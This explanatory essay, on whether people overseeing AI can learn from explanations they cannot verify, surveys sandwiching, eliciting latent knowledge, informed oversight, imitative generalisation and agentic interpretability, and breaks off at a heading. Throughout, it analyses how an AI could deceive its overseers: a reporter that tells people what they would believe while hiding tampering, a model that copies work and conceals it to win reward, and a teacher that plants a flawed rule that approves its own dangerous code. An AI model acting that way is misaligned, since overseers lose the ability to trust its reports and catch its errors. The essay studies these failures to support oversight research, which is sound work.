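# Whether humans can learn from AI explanations they cannot verify

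## What does it mean to learn from an explanation you cannot check?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that the people responsible for it often cannot judge unaided. One proposed remedy is for the systems to explain their work, so that people learn enough to judge it themselves. But someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the work usually cannot judge the explanation either, so she may have to trust the explanation before she can learn from it.

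The conditions for this already exist in software development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper's own analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that code output rose while human reviewers left fewer comments per line.

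### The basic terms

An *overseer* is the person or group that judges what an AI system does or says. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. The harder the task, the more people need such methods. People who rate AI outputs are already inconsistent and biased, and *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that these problems become more pronounced when the outputs are hard to evaluate.

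An *explanation* is an account of why something is so. In the literature that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) draws on, a proper explanation is also contrastive, meaning it accounts for why one thing is the case rather than a particular alternative. For example, someone who asks why a line of code is dangerous usually wants to know why that line is dangerous when the similar one above it is fine. An AI's explanation can be about the world (why the line is dangerous) or about the AI itself (why it flagged the line). The second kind raises a question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the AI's answer.

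*Verification* means establishing that a claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. Rereading an explanation does not verify it, and neither does asking the same AI whether it is sure. An *unverifiable explanation* is one that a given person cannot check with the time, skill and tools she has. Another person might be able to check it, so it matters who the overseer is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that overseers may work individually or in teams, and within one organisation or across several.

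If nobody can judge a very capable AI system's work, nobody can score an experiment on how well people oversee it. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including written materials. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with no clinical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The non-experts stand in for future overseers, who will have a capable and possibly untrustworthy assistant and no experts to check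 their work.

### An invented case

A hypothetical code reviewer at a software company reads the changes that an AI system writes and decides whether they go into the product. She knows the common security flaws, but one class is new to her. One component of a program inspects a request and passes it as harmless, then a second component reads the same text by slightly different conventions and does something harmful. Similarly, one clerk might approve the date "03/04" reading it as 3 April, and another might act on it reading it as 4 March.

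The AI teaches her a rule for recognising the flaw. She should flag any place where one component checks a request and another component, with its own way of reading the text, acts on it. She can make an exception if both components read the text with the same software library. The AI also gives her a clear explanation of the rule, two worked examples and an account of why the exception is safe, all of which make sense to her.

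Now suppose the exception is wrong, because the library reads text differently depending on its settings. The rule would still work most of the time, but it would also lead her to approve a particular kind of dangerous code, some of it written by the AI that taught her the rule.

### What there is to check

The reviewer could test the rule, which is the conclusion of the AI's explanation. She would need pieces of code that someone has already sorted into flawed and sound without the AI's help. She would apply the rule to each and count the dangerous pieces it misses and the safe ones it flags. This is an *independent check*, a test whose result does not depend on the AI that gave the explanation or on standards learned from it. If she has no such collection, she can try to attack the code. A working attack on a flagged place shows that the flaw there is real. The rule's exception is harder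 to test, because it implies that no attack of this kind will work on the code it covers, and a hundred failed attempts do not rule out that the next will succeed. She also has to know how to build the attacks, which is close to what she hoped to learn from the lesson.

She could instead follow the argument step by step and check whether the two components read the text differently, whether an outsider can control the text, and whether the shared library guarantees a shared reading. Each of these is a smaller claim than the rule, and she might settle some of them from the library's documentation. Step-by-step checking has a good record where the steps are well defined. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that when training models for mathematical reasoning, supervising the intermediate steps can give better results than supervising only the outcome. *Trustworthy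 Agentic AI* (2026) says the method reaches its limit when the steps no longer have answers that anyone can check locally, as often happens in open-ended work.

An explanation can reach a correct conclusion through incorrect reasoning. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a human study of news verification in which 25% of the explanations from the language model GPT-4 gave incorrect rationales for correct labels. Such an error matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether a news item is reliable, but it matters more to a learner, who will apply the rationale to the next item.

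The only thing left to check is the source. The reviewer might ask how this AI's earlier rules turned out when someone could test them, or whether anything in its training would favour persuasive answers over true ones. Philosophers of testimony, who study what people may believe on another's word, have long disagreed about whether a hearer must have beliefs about the speaker's reliability, or whether it is enough that the speaker is in fact reliable (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Testimony*). Actual reliability may be enough in ordinary life, but it can hardly be enough for an overseer, whose task is to find out whether the system is reliable.

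### Why checking fails

Often the obstacle is time. In one of Bowman and colleagues' tasks, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a short story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A college-educated reader could answer the questions after reading the story properly. The reviewer is in this position if she could trace both components through the program in a week but has only until the afternoon. Bodkin and colleagues expect this kind of failure early, since the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

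Extra time does not help someone who lacks the relevant expertise. The other task in the same experiment used questions largely from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams, and many of the questions require specialised knowledge that most people lack. An organisation can find an expert, which makes the explanation verifiable for the overseers as a group, but some tasks exceed any single expert's ability. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from such tasks and tries to get useful evaluations from the weaker judgements that people can still give.

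Some claims depend on facts that only the AI has. If the reviewer asks why the system flagged one place and not another, the answer is a claim about the system's internal workings. Nobody wrote those workings down as instructions, and nobody can currently read them from the model's code and parameters in any general way. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this in their proposal, under which auditors would question developers about AI-assisted research without letting them consult an AI. The developers would have to show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves, but they would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands.

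Finally, a claim may have no test yet. Suppose the AI adds that its rule will still catch this class of flaw in software written five years from now. No expert can look that up, and inspecting the AI's internals would not settle it, because the AI does not have the answer either. Testing the claim would require either waiting or a new method.

The type of obstacle matters in practice because money can buy reviewing hours and often expertise, but it cannot at present buy a general way of reading a model's internals or a test that nobody has devised. The reviewer's rule involves several of the obstacles at once. Finding out whether the library has settings that change how it reads input takes time, and judging whether an attacker could exploit them takes expertise. Finding out whether the AI left them out by mistake requires information about the AI itself.

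### Belief, understanding and skill

After the lesson, the reviewer may believe that a certain pattern of code is dangerous. She may also understand why, so that she could say what would change if both components read the text identically. And she may have learned to spot the flaw in code she has never seen. She can believe the rule without understanding it, or understand it in the lesson and still miss the flaw on a busy day.

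Philosophers disagree over whether testimony can pass on understanding. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who say it cannot "pessimists" and those who say it can "optimists". Both camps compare understanding with ordinary knowledge, which testimony can pass on. The dispute matters for oversight because, if the pessimists are right, the AI can give the reviewer materials and examples, but any understanding she gains is partly her own work. That work might involve some checking, but not necessarily enough to expose a false exception.

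The difference between belief and skill is easier to define. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly, where the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A person might remember only that the drink works, which is a belief, or learn to compare a trial's participants with the group a claim describes, which is a skill she can use on any topic. Trattner's measure of success is what people can do months later, on new claims and without the assistant. This measure is demanding because people have to notice, without being prompted, that a new claim calls for the comparison. The more general term is *retained learning*, which means what a person can do afterwards, on new cases, without the AI.

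Trattner counts any attempt to work out an answer from the evidence as a check, even if the learner gets it wrong, but doesn't count copying a correct answer. This makes sense for a theory of learning, but it means a learner can check an answer without verifying it. Trattner also assumes that after every attempt the learner receives a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. The reviewer has no such source. She can practise the AI's rule, remember it for years and apply it without error, but the exception will still be false.

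### Learning and verification come apart

A person can verify a claim and learn nothing except that it is true. Cryptographers have made this idea precise in the *zero-knowledge proof*. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls differ in colour, the friend answers correctly every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly all twenty times is one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or roughly one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he still cannot tell which is red.

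*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined zero-knowledge proofs mathematically and gave the first examples for problems with no known efficient solution, which concern quadratic residues. A number *y* is a quadratic residue modulo *x* if the square of some whole number leaves remainder *y* when divided by *x*. To test the claim that *y* is not a residue, the party doing the checking (the verifier) squares a random number and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to multiply the square by *y*. It then sends the remainder on division by *x* to the other party (the prover), who has to say how the coin fell. If the claim is true, the two kinds of message differ and a sufficiently powerful prover can tell them apart. If it is false, they look alike, and a cheating prover passes *n* rounds with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>.

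This simple version can leak information. A verifier who breaks the rules could send a number it chose itself and learn whether that number is a residue, which it may have had no way to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built a stricter protocol. They call a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier could have generated everything it sees in the exchange by itself, given only that the claim is true. The verifier has to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses, but it doesn't have to trust the prover or know how the prover works.

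The reviewer could be in a similar position. If the AI broke into a test copy of the program whenever she asked but never showed her how, she would have good reason to believe that the program had a flaw, but she would be no better at finding the next one.

The Gifford lecture *Belief and Evidence (II)* observes that English schoolboys all know that Charles II regained the throne in 1660 and that the Romans once ruled Britain. They know this from testimony alone. A preference for informative statements, even ones that cannot be checked, seems to start early. In a study reported in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children relied more on informative statements whose accuracy they did not know than on tautologies, which were certain to be true but taught them nothing. By age five, this preference was significant on every measure. The preference is reasonable, because a child who accepted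 only what she could verify would learn very little.

The pupil has an advantage that the reviewer may lack, because historians have examined the documents behind the schoolbook and did not learn how to do so from the schoolbook itself. The AI's rule may be new to everyone at the reviewer's company, and if she teaches it to her colleagues, their agreement adds no evidence that it is true. Unlike the pupil, she also wants to use the lesson to judge her teacher's work. This is the *bootstrapping problem*, in which she must trust the AI's explanation to gain the knowledge she needs to judge whether it deserved that trust. The question is whether such lessons can make her a better judge of the AI's code, and how she could tell that they had without taking the AI's word for it.

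## Why would supervising an AI depend on people learning from it?

Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI answers honestly when people cannot check its answers, and plans in which people learn from AI are attempts to work around this problem. If an AI answered every question honestly, its overseer would rarely need to learn from it. A code reviewer, for example, could ask whether a change was dangerous and act on the answer.

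*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a problem with plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. Some of that research may involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate, so developers would have to train the agents to be reliable at tasks that are hard to supervise. The two leading approaches are scalable oversight and *generalisation*. In generalisation, developers train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to harder ones. If that were dependable, people would need to know much less.

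### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this may not be dependable. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owners don't know how to operate the devices well, so an AI does it for them. The AI uses a *predictor*, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

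Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but anyone can watch the predicted video and see whether the diamond is there. However, a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera also produces a video of a diamond. The search could settle on such a sequence because it scores well. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect that sophisticated enough plans could defeat them too.

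To predict that the video will look normal after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its workings. The owners could therefore add a *reporter*, a second component that uses those workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If an honest reporter answered "no", the owners could reject the plan without having to learn how the theft would have worked.

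People train the reporter by labeling cases they are sure about, such as plans from a weak AI that tampers only in obvious ways. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but describe two different reporters that the training could produce.

The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and picks the matching phrase. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both answer "yes" when the diamond is plainly safe and "no" when someone has plainly stolen it. If a thief has hidden the theft perfectly, the translator answers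 "no" but the simulator answers "yes".

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. People can label only the cases they understand, and on those cases the two reporters give identical answers, so they have identical loss and the labels don't favour the honest one. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it repeats them and so has a lower loss than the translator, which answers correctly. If the reporter were a human simulator, the search would again favour any tampering good enough to fool a person.

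Christiano and colleagues test training strategies through a kind of game, in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the strategy. They do not claim that training would usually produce the simulator. The method suits people who want a guarantee that holds however capable AI becomes, but it does not estimate how often a strategy would fail in practice.

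### What correct feedback leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In their simplest example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The trainers also see the reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so they can reward correct answers about the temperature. Nobody measures sunshine, which affects the other measurements. The AI may be able to infer it from them, but the trainers cannot make the reward depend on it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to reward, and sunshine is *latent* for the trainers.

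In their terms, an answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. They prove that in suitable environments, truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI that is in a position to work out the answer. This gives some reason to teach honesty by rewarding true answers, but outside the training cases the AI might give the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human.

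They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the optimally performing AIs over the others may still produce an evaluation simulator.

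The indifference condition matters because the theorem covers only methods that select an AI purely by its behaviour in training. A method with some other reason to prefer the honest AI falls outside it. Christiano and colleagues had already looked for such reasons. They considered penalising complicated reporters, since a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. They also found counterexamples to their other penalties, although some narrowed the range of cases in which the simulator would win.

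Some later work has moved from theory to testing. Friedl and colleagues point to benchmarks by Roger and colleagues (2023) for detecting tampered measurements, and to methods that try to predict a language model's beliefs from its internals. They also call for more experiments, including tests of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

In one of their examples, which is close to the code reviewer's situation, an AI learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that an engineer supplies. All the labels are correct, but the AI is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It may have learned to predict which code is correct, or which code the engineer would call correct. The engineer cannot find out which by testing the AI on more code that she can check herself.

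The overseer could tell an honest AI from a simulation if she were able to label harder cases. Sometimes that takes a new instrument. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that Johann Galle then saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In another of their examples, the overseer already has the data, because a drone sends her all the readings from its laser range-finder, but she cannot interpret them. If she learned to, she could label cases that she previously had to leave out, and an honest AI and a simulation might give different answers on some of them.

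### Rewarding the AI for explaining itself

In 2016, Paul Christiano posed a related problem, which he called *informed oversight*. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Christiano's example, which *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* takes up, is an AI that uses the books in a library to write an original critical analysis. The overseer wants to reward original work and penalise plagiarism. She might miss plagiarism even if she is cleverer than the AI, because she would have to search the whole library for a source the AI already has.

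An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for its explanation as well as its work. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a version Christiano suggested, in which the AI chooses an action and an explanation to maximise the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out that this has a problem when a good explanation would lower the rating.

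Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the overseer would give an original essay 7 points and a copied one 9, because it reads better, but only 1 if she knew that the AI had copied it. She also gives points for informativeness: 1 for an ordinary account of how the AI wrote the original essay, 5 for a confession of plagiarism, and 0 for an empty explanation. The original essay then earns 8 points in total, the copied essay with a confession earns 6, and the copied essay with an empty explanation earns 9, so the AI does best by copying and hiding it. If the points for informativeness were tripled, the copied essay with a confession would earn 16 points and the original essay only 10, so the AI would do best by copying in order to confess.

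One could instead reward explanations for what they enable people to do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals from a contest to solve the SmartVault problem. Some contestants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a person predict what the video will show next. The Center objects that a human simulator may do better on this test than an honest reporter. Suppose a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal. If an honest reporter tells a person only that the diamond is gone, she will wrongly expect the video to show an empty pedestal. If a human simulator tells her that the diamond is safe, she will expect to see a diamond, and the video will appear to show one. A simulator needs more computation if it has to match future video, but the Center thinks it could find ways to reduce the amount.

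The example matters for any test of what people learn from AI, because an explanation can improve someone's predictions about everything she can observe and still be false about what she most wants to know.

### Teaching the people who label

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to widen the range of cases that people can label correctly. In their first approach, which involves no AI teaching, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result herself. She knows what she did, so her labels can be right where an observer's would be wrong. Suppose a person who went looking could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong and is penalized.

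But a reporter that imitated someone who checked all one hundred flaws would get every such case right. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The operator could not have supplied labelled examples of that attack, because she could not have planned it.

So the next step is to change what people know. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" as a loose term for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading, experiments and arguments. AI assistants could do much of this work faster and on a larger scale, then teach people the results. People could use what they learn to operate the vault in more sophisticated ways and to label what happened.

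The obvious worry is that the assistants may be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate, in which people judge small pieces of a larger argument, try to address this. Christiano and colleagues find a gap even when they assume that the assistants do science well and describe the results as honestly as they can, within the time and resources they have.

The gap comes from how the predictor got its knowledge. *Gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it fits the data a little better. No one has to understand these adjustments, whereas human knowledge grows through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. Christiano and colleagues mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. Training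 a future version of it might take far fewer resources than training a model that could also break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does.

Suppose, using invented figures, that training the SmartVault's predictor takes 100 units of computation and its owners will use another 10 to make it safe. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 500. With 10 units, the assistants can teach part of it honestly and well, and people then label many more cases correctly than before. A reporter that simulates these people gets all of those cases right, but it fails to report any tampering that relies on what the assistants didn't have enough computation to teach.

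This counterexample matters less with a larger budget, because in the invented case an organisation willing to use 500 units could close the gap. But Christiano and colleagues insist on a solution that needs only slightly more resources than the unsafe system, because they expect that someone will otherwise build the unsafe one. The claim about the relative resources needed is also a conjecture. They accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would undermine the counterexample, but they don't see how such an argument would go.

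So far, the code reviewer has been unable to tell whether the AI's lesson was true. In Christiano and colleagues' scenario, the lesson is true and she can assume the AI is honest, but she still cannot judge the parts of its work that depend on things it had no time to teach her.

Several contestants proposed training a reporter on the judgements of people given more and more time to investigate, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter might only learn to imitate people somewhat better informed than any who supplied labels. It also allows that a simulator of very well-informed people could be too slow or complicated for training to favour, or could answer every question correctly, though nobody had shown either.

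### Searching for instructions that people can use

If gradient descent finds knowledge more cheaply than science does, perhaps it could search for knowledge in a form that people can use. This is the idea of *imitative generalisation*, which Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, sets out as a simplified version of a proposal by Christiano. The search is for a set of instructions, *z*, that would help people label data correctly. It looks for the *z* with the highest score, where

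*score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z)*

The *prior* is how probable people consider the instructions before seeing how well they work. *P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z)* is the probability that a person following the instructions assigns to the correct label *y<sub>i</sub>* for item *x<sub>i</sub>*. The sum runs over all the items with known labels. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is Bayes' rule for choosing the most probable hypothesis. Human judgement supplies both the prior and the label probabilities.

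In Barnes's example, labellers have to name the breeds of dogs in photographs. They know what dogs are but cannot recognise a husky. They have correctly labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow, and they need to label new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky, since this works perfectly on the labelled photographs.

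The numbers below are invented. There are 20 labelled photographs, ten of huskies on snow and ten of other dogs on grass. All logarithms are natural.

| Instructions for recognising a husky | Prior | Log prior | Probability given to each correct label | Summed log likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | 95% | −1.0 | **−5.6** |
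| Any dog in a picture whose lower half is mostly white | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 99% | −0.2 | **−11.7** |
| A small dog with a smooth coat and drooping ears | 1 in 50 | −3.9 | 20% | −32.2 | **−36.1** |

The wolf-like description gets the highest overall score. The rule about white pixels fits the labelled photographs slightly better because people find it easier to apply, but they consider it a very unlikely account of what a breed is. The description of a small dog has the highest prior of the three. It sounds like something from a breed guide, and a labeller who has never seen a husky has no reason to doubt it until it repeatedly leads her to the wrong label. Because plausible instructions are easy to produce, Barnes's scheme scores instructions partly by how well people can predict labels with them. The labels come from outside the AI, so this part of the score is an independent check.

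People could not test every candidate themselves. Barnes proposes training one model to imitate their judgements of plausibility and another to imitate how they label items when following instructions. The models do most of the scoring, and their makers retrain them as the search moves on to new kinds of instructions. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns from those labels. Each model has to imitate people only on the kinds of cases it saw in training, because people decide how to apply what they learned to new kinds.

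The prior does not always keep people from choosing the wrong description. In the invented example, the rule about white pixels gains a little on the wolf-like description with each photograph. If the labelled huskies were always on snow, the rule would overtake the description at 168 photographs. More photographs of this kind would make the choice worse, unless people could apply the correct description as reliably as the rule.

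This test could also miss the code reviewer's false exception. If none of her labelled code uses the shared library with unusual settings, the AI's rule gives the right answer every time, and so does a corrected rule that allows the exception only if both components use the same settings. Because both rules fit the labelled code equally well, her choice depends on which she finds more plausible, and she already found the AI's version convincing.

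If *z* is text, it may have to be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that words can convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. People could perhaps follow a long description of dogs, because their visual system already does much of the processing, but it is less clear how anyone would follow instructions on protein folding. Barnes suggests that *z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person labelling the photographs, for example, would need text instructions that took her through each picture pixel by pixel. If she had a network with notes on which parts respond to pointed ears or a fluffy coat, she could run it on each picture and reason from the results.

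The notes might be wrong. A part that detects snow could be described in its note as a husky detector, and it would do just as well on the labelled photographs. The hope is that people would notice that nothing about ears or coats feeds into the supposed husky detector and judge the note implausible. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, largely because nobody knows whether such notes could let people understand a network well enough to use everything it has learned.

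The same uncertainty applies to *Microscope AI*, a proposal in which researchers train a model, study what it has learned with tools for inspecting its internals, and use the knowledge themselves without ever putting the model to work directly. This avoids deploying anything that acts like an agent, and people can inspect each piece of knowledge before they rely on it. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something that people can understand, whereas Microscope AI would extract it from a finished model. In a small example from Barnes, a team at OpenAI built a collection of pictures showing what the parts of several image-recognition networks respond to, and its members learned a lot about distinguishing dog breeds by looking through it. The anecdote is encouraging, although they could also have learned about dog breeds from a book.

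### When familiar concepts drop out

Christiano and colleagues raise another counterexample, *ontology mismatch*, which could arise even if imitative generalisation works as intended. An ontology here is the set of concepts that someone or something uses to describe the world. They hope the search would add to human concepts without changing the familiar ones. It might teach people more about transistors, for instance, while "diamond" and "robber" kept their meanings. But the ontology that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers at all. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and have no way to tell whether the diamond was still in the room. Or the words might remain while their meanings shifted, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

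An AI might model the world only in terms of atoms, but Christiano and colleagues think such a tidy mismatch with human concepts is unlikely. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which an AI's workings don't correspond to anything people would recognise as concepts. Large language models already contain some structures that researchers can recognise and many that they cannot. Friedl and colleagues exclude this difficulty from their theorems by assuming that the AI and its trainers describe the world with the same variables.

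Christiano and colleagues also reply to their own counterexample. They suggest that people may not need to discover the better picture through science, because they would have it in front of them. They compare this to receiving from aliens a program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it run. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to work out the program from scratch, but people who already had it might match its parts to everyday things much sooner, perhaps in a few years, and their understanding might then "click into place".

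*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not treat this as enough, because it aims to describe how people would recognise a correct match for any picture of the world they might receive. Many people have felt something click into place and later found they were mistaken, as the code reviewer did with the AI's exception. If people train a reporter on matches that seem right to them, it may again tell them what seems right. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the SmartVault problem has a solution that works in the worst case.

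### An AI that models its pupil

The proposals so far treat human learning as a means of producing better labels. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, value people's understanding itself, as a way to keep up with increasingly powerful systems. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work and why they behave as they do, and researchers mostly examine a model from outside. In *agentic interpretability*, the model helps by taking the initiative to explain itself over a long conversation. It works out what the user knows and finds confusing, and the user comes to understand the model better.

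They base the teaching on an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. An AI that could identify these tasks for a particular user could choose its lessons accordingly. They imagine a chess system that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then sets her puzzles that lead step by step to a concept no human has used. This extends an earlier study in which grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. They also suggest training a model on the whole history of a development project, so that it could identify gaps in the developers' knowledge and point out patterns they had missed.

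All this requires the AI to be a cooperative teacher. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if a model successfully deceives people, agentic interpretability may not be the right tool, and directly inspecting the model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They argued for pursuing it anyway, partly because they judged in 2025 that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted people to catch up while this lasted. But a dishonest system could also use the method's main strength, because an AI that can predict what a person will understand can also predict fairly well which errors that person would miss.

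They do suggest a method for models that might be deceptive, called *open-model surgery*. Researchers would talk to a model while altering its internals, for example by cutting connections or strengthening certain signals, and would ask it to explain what changed. Surgeons similarly talk to patients during awake brain surgery to find out what each region does. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the evidence researchers produced as they worked, and it might fail.

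But an inconsistency would be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues note that models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, much as fluent speakers often cannot state the grammar of their own language. If a model wrongly describes a change to its internals, the cause could be deception or this limited insight. Either way, the researchers would learn that its explanation was unreliable, which is useful.

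Kim and colleagues also propose a way to measure what people learn. To test whether a user has learned one of the model's concepts, researchers can show her new examples and compare her answers with the model's. For a chess concept, she would judge whether it applied to positions she had not seen before. If researchers cannot obtain the model's answers, they can look for an effect on a further goal, such as improving her chess rating.

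A higher rating is evidence that the concept is good, because it comes from winning games against other players, whose moves do not depend on the AI that gave the lessons. Agreement with the model shows only that the player learned what the AI taught. If the code reviewer were tested on agreement with the AI, she would get full marks by approving exactly the code it would approve, including the dangerous code that its exception lets through.

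## Does trusting before checking make the reasoning circular?

The code reviewer wants to use the AI's lesson to judge the AI's code, and this is where the bootstrapping problem arises. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. To judge the AI's work, the overseer needs knowledge that she can get only from the AI's explanation.
2. She can get knowledge from the explanation only if she already has good reason to trust it.
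3. She can have good reason to trust it only if she can already judge the AI's work of this kind.
4. She cannot yet judge the AI's work of this kind.

It follows that she never will. She has no good reason to trust the explanation, so she gains no knowledge from it and will be no better placed tomorrow.

The argument is valid, so anyone who expects people to learn oversight from an AI's own lessons has to reject a premise. Premise 4 only describes the reviewer's situation. The *inductive* reply is that premise 3 is false because a weaker AI the reviewer already trusts could help her assess the explanation. The *restrictive* reply is that premise 1 is false because she could insist on work in a form she can already check. The *delayed* reply is that premise 2 is false because she could believe the lesson provisionally and then test it.

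The word "bootstrapping" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, use it for certifying a source using its own outputs, which most of them think is a mistake. AI safety researchers use it for a plan in which one generation of AI systems helps supervise the next. Whether this plan repeats the mistake depends on the grounds for trusting each generation.

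### A driver and her fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the standard example of the mistake in 2000. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she does not know that it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. She does the same when it reads "half" or "a quarter". After enough readings, she has found no errors and infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked inside the tank.

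Vogel used the example to criticise *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her way of generalising from many cases are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that she has learned something about the gauge.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is wider, affecting every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Such theories make some knowledge too easy to get. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses one of Cohen's cases, in which his son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. He seems to have answered his son's worry without looking at the lights.

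If the reviewer used the AI's rule to mark the AI's past verdicts, she would be doing the same as Roxanne. She would mark as safe any code that the AI had approved because of the false exception, and the AI would get a perfect record. A shorter version is to ask the AI whether its lesson was right, which Barnett (2013) calls self-verification in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. His example is a visitor to an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. A knave would also have said yes, and a fool would have said it half the time.

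### Where Roxanne goes wrong

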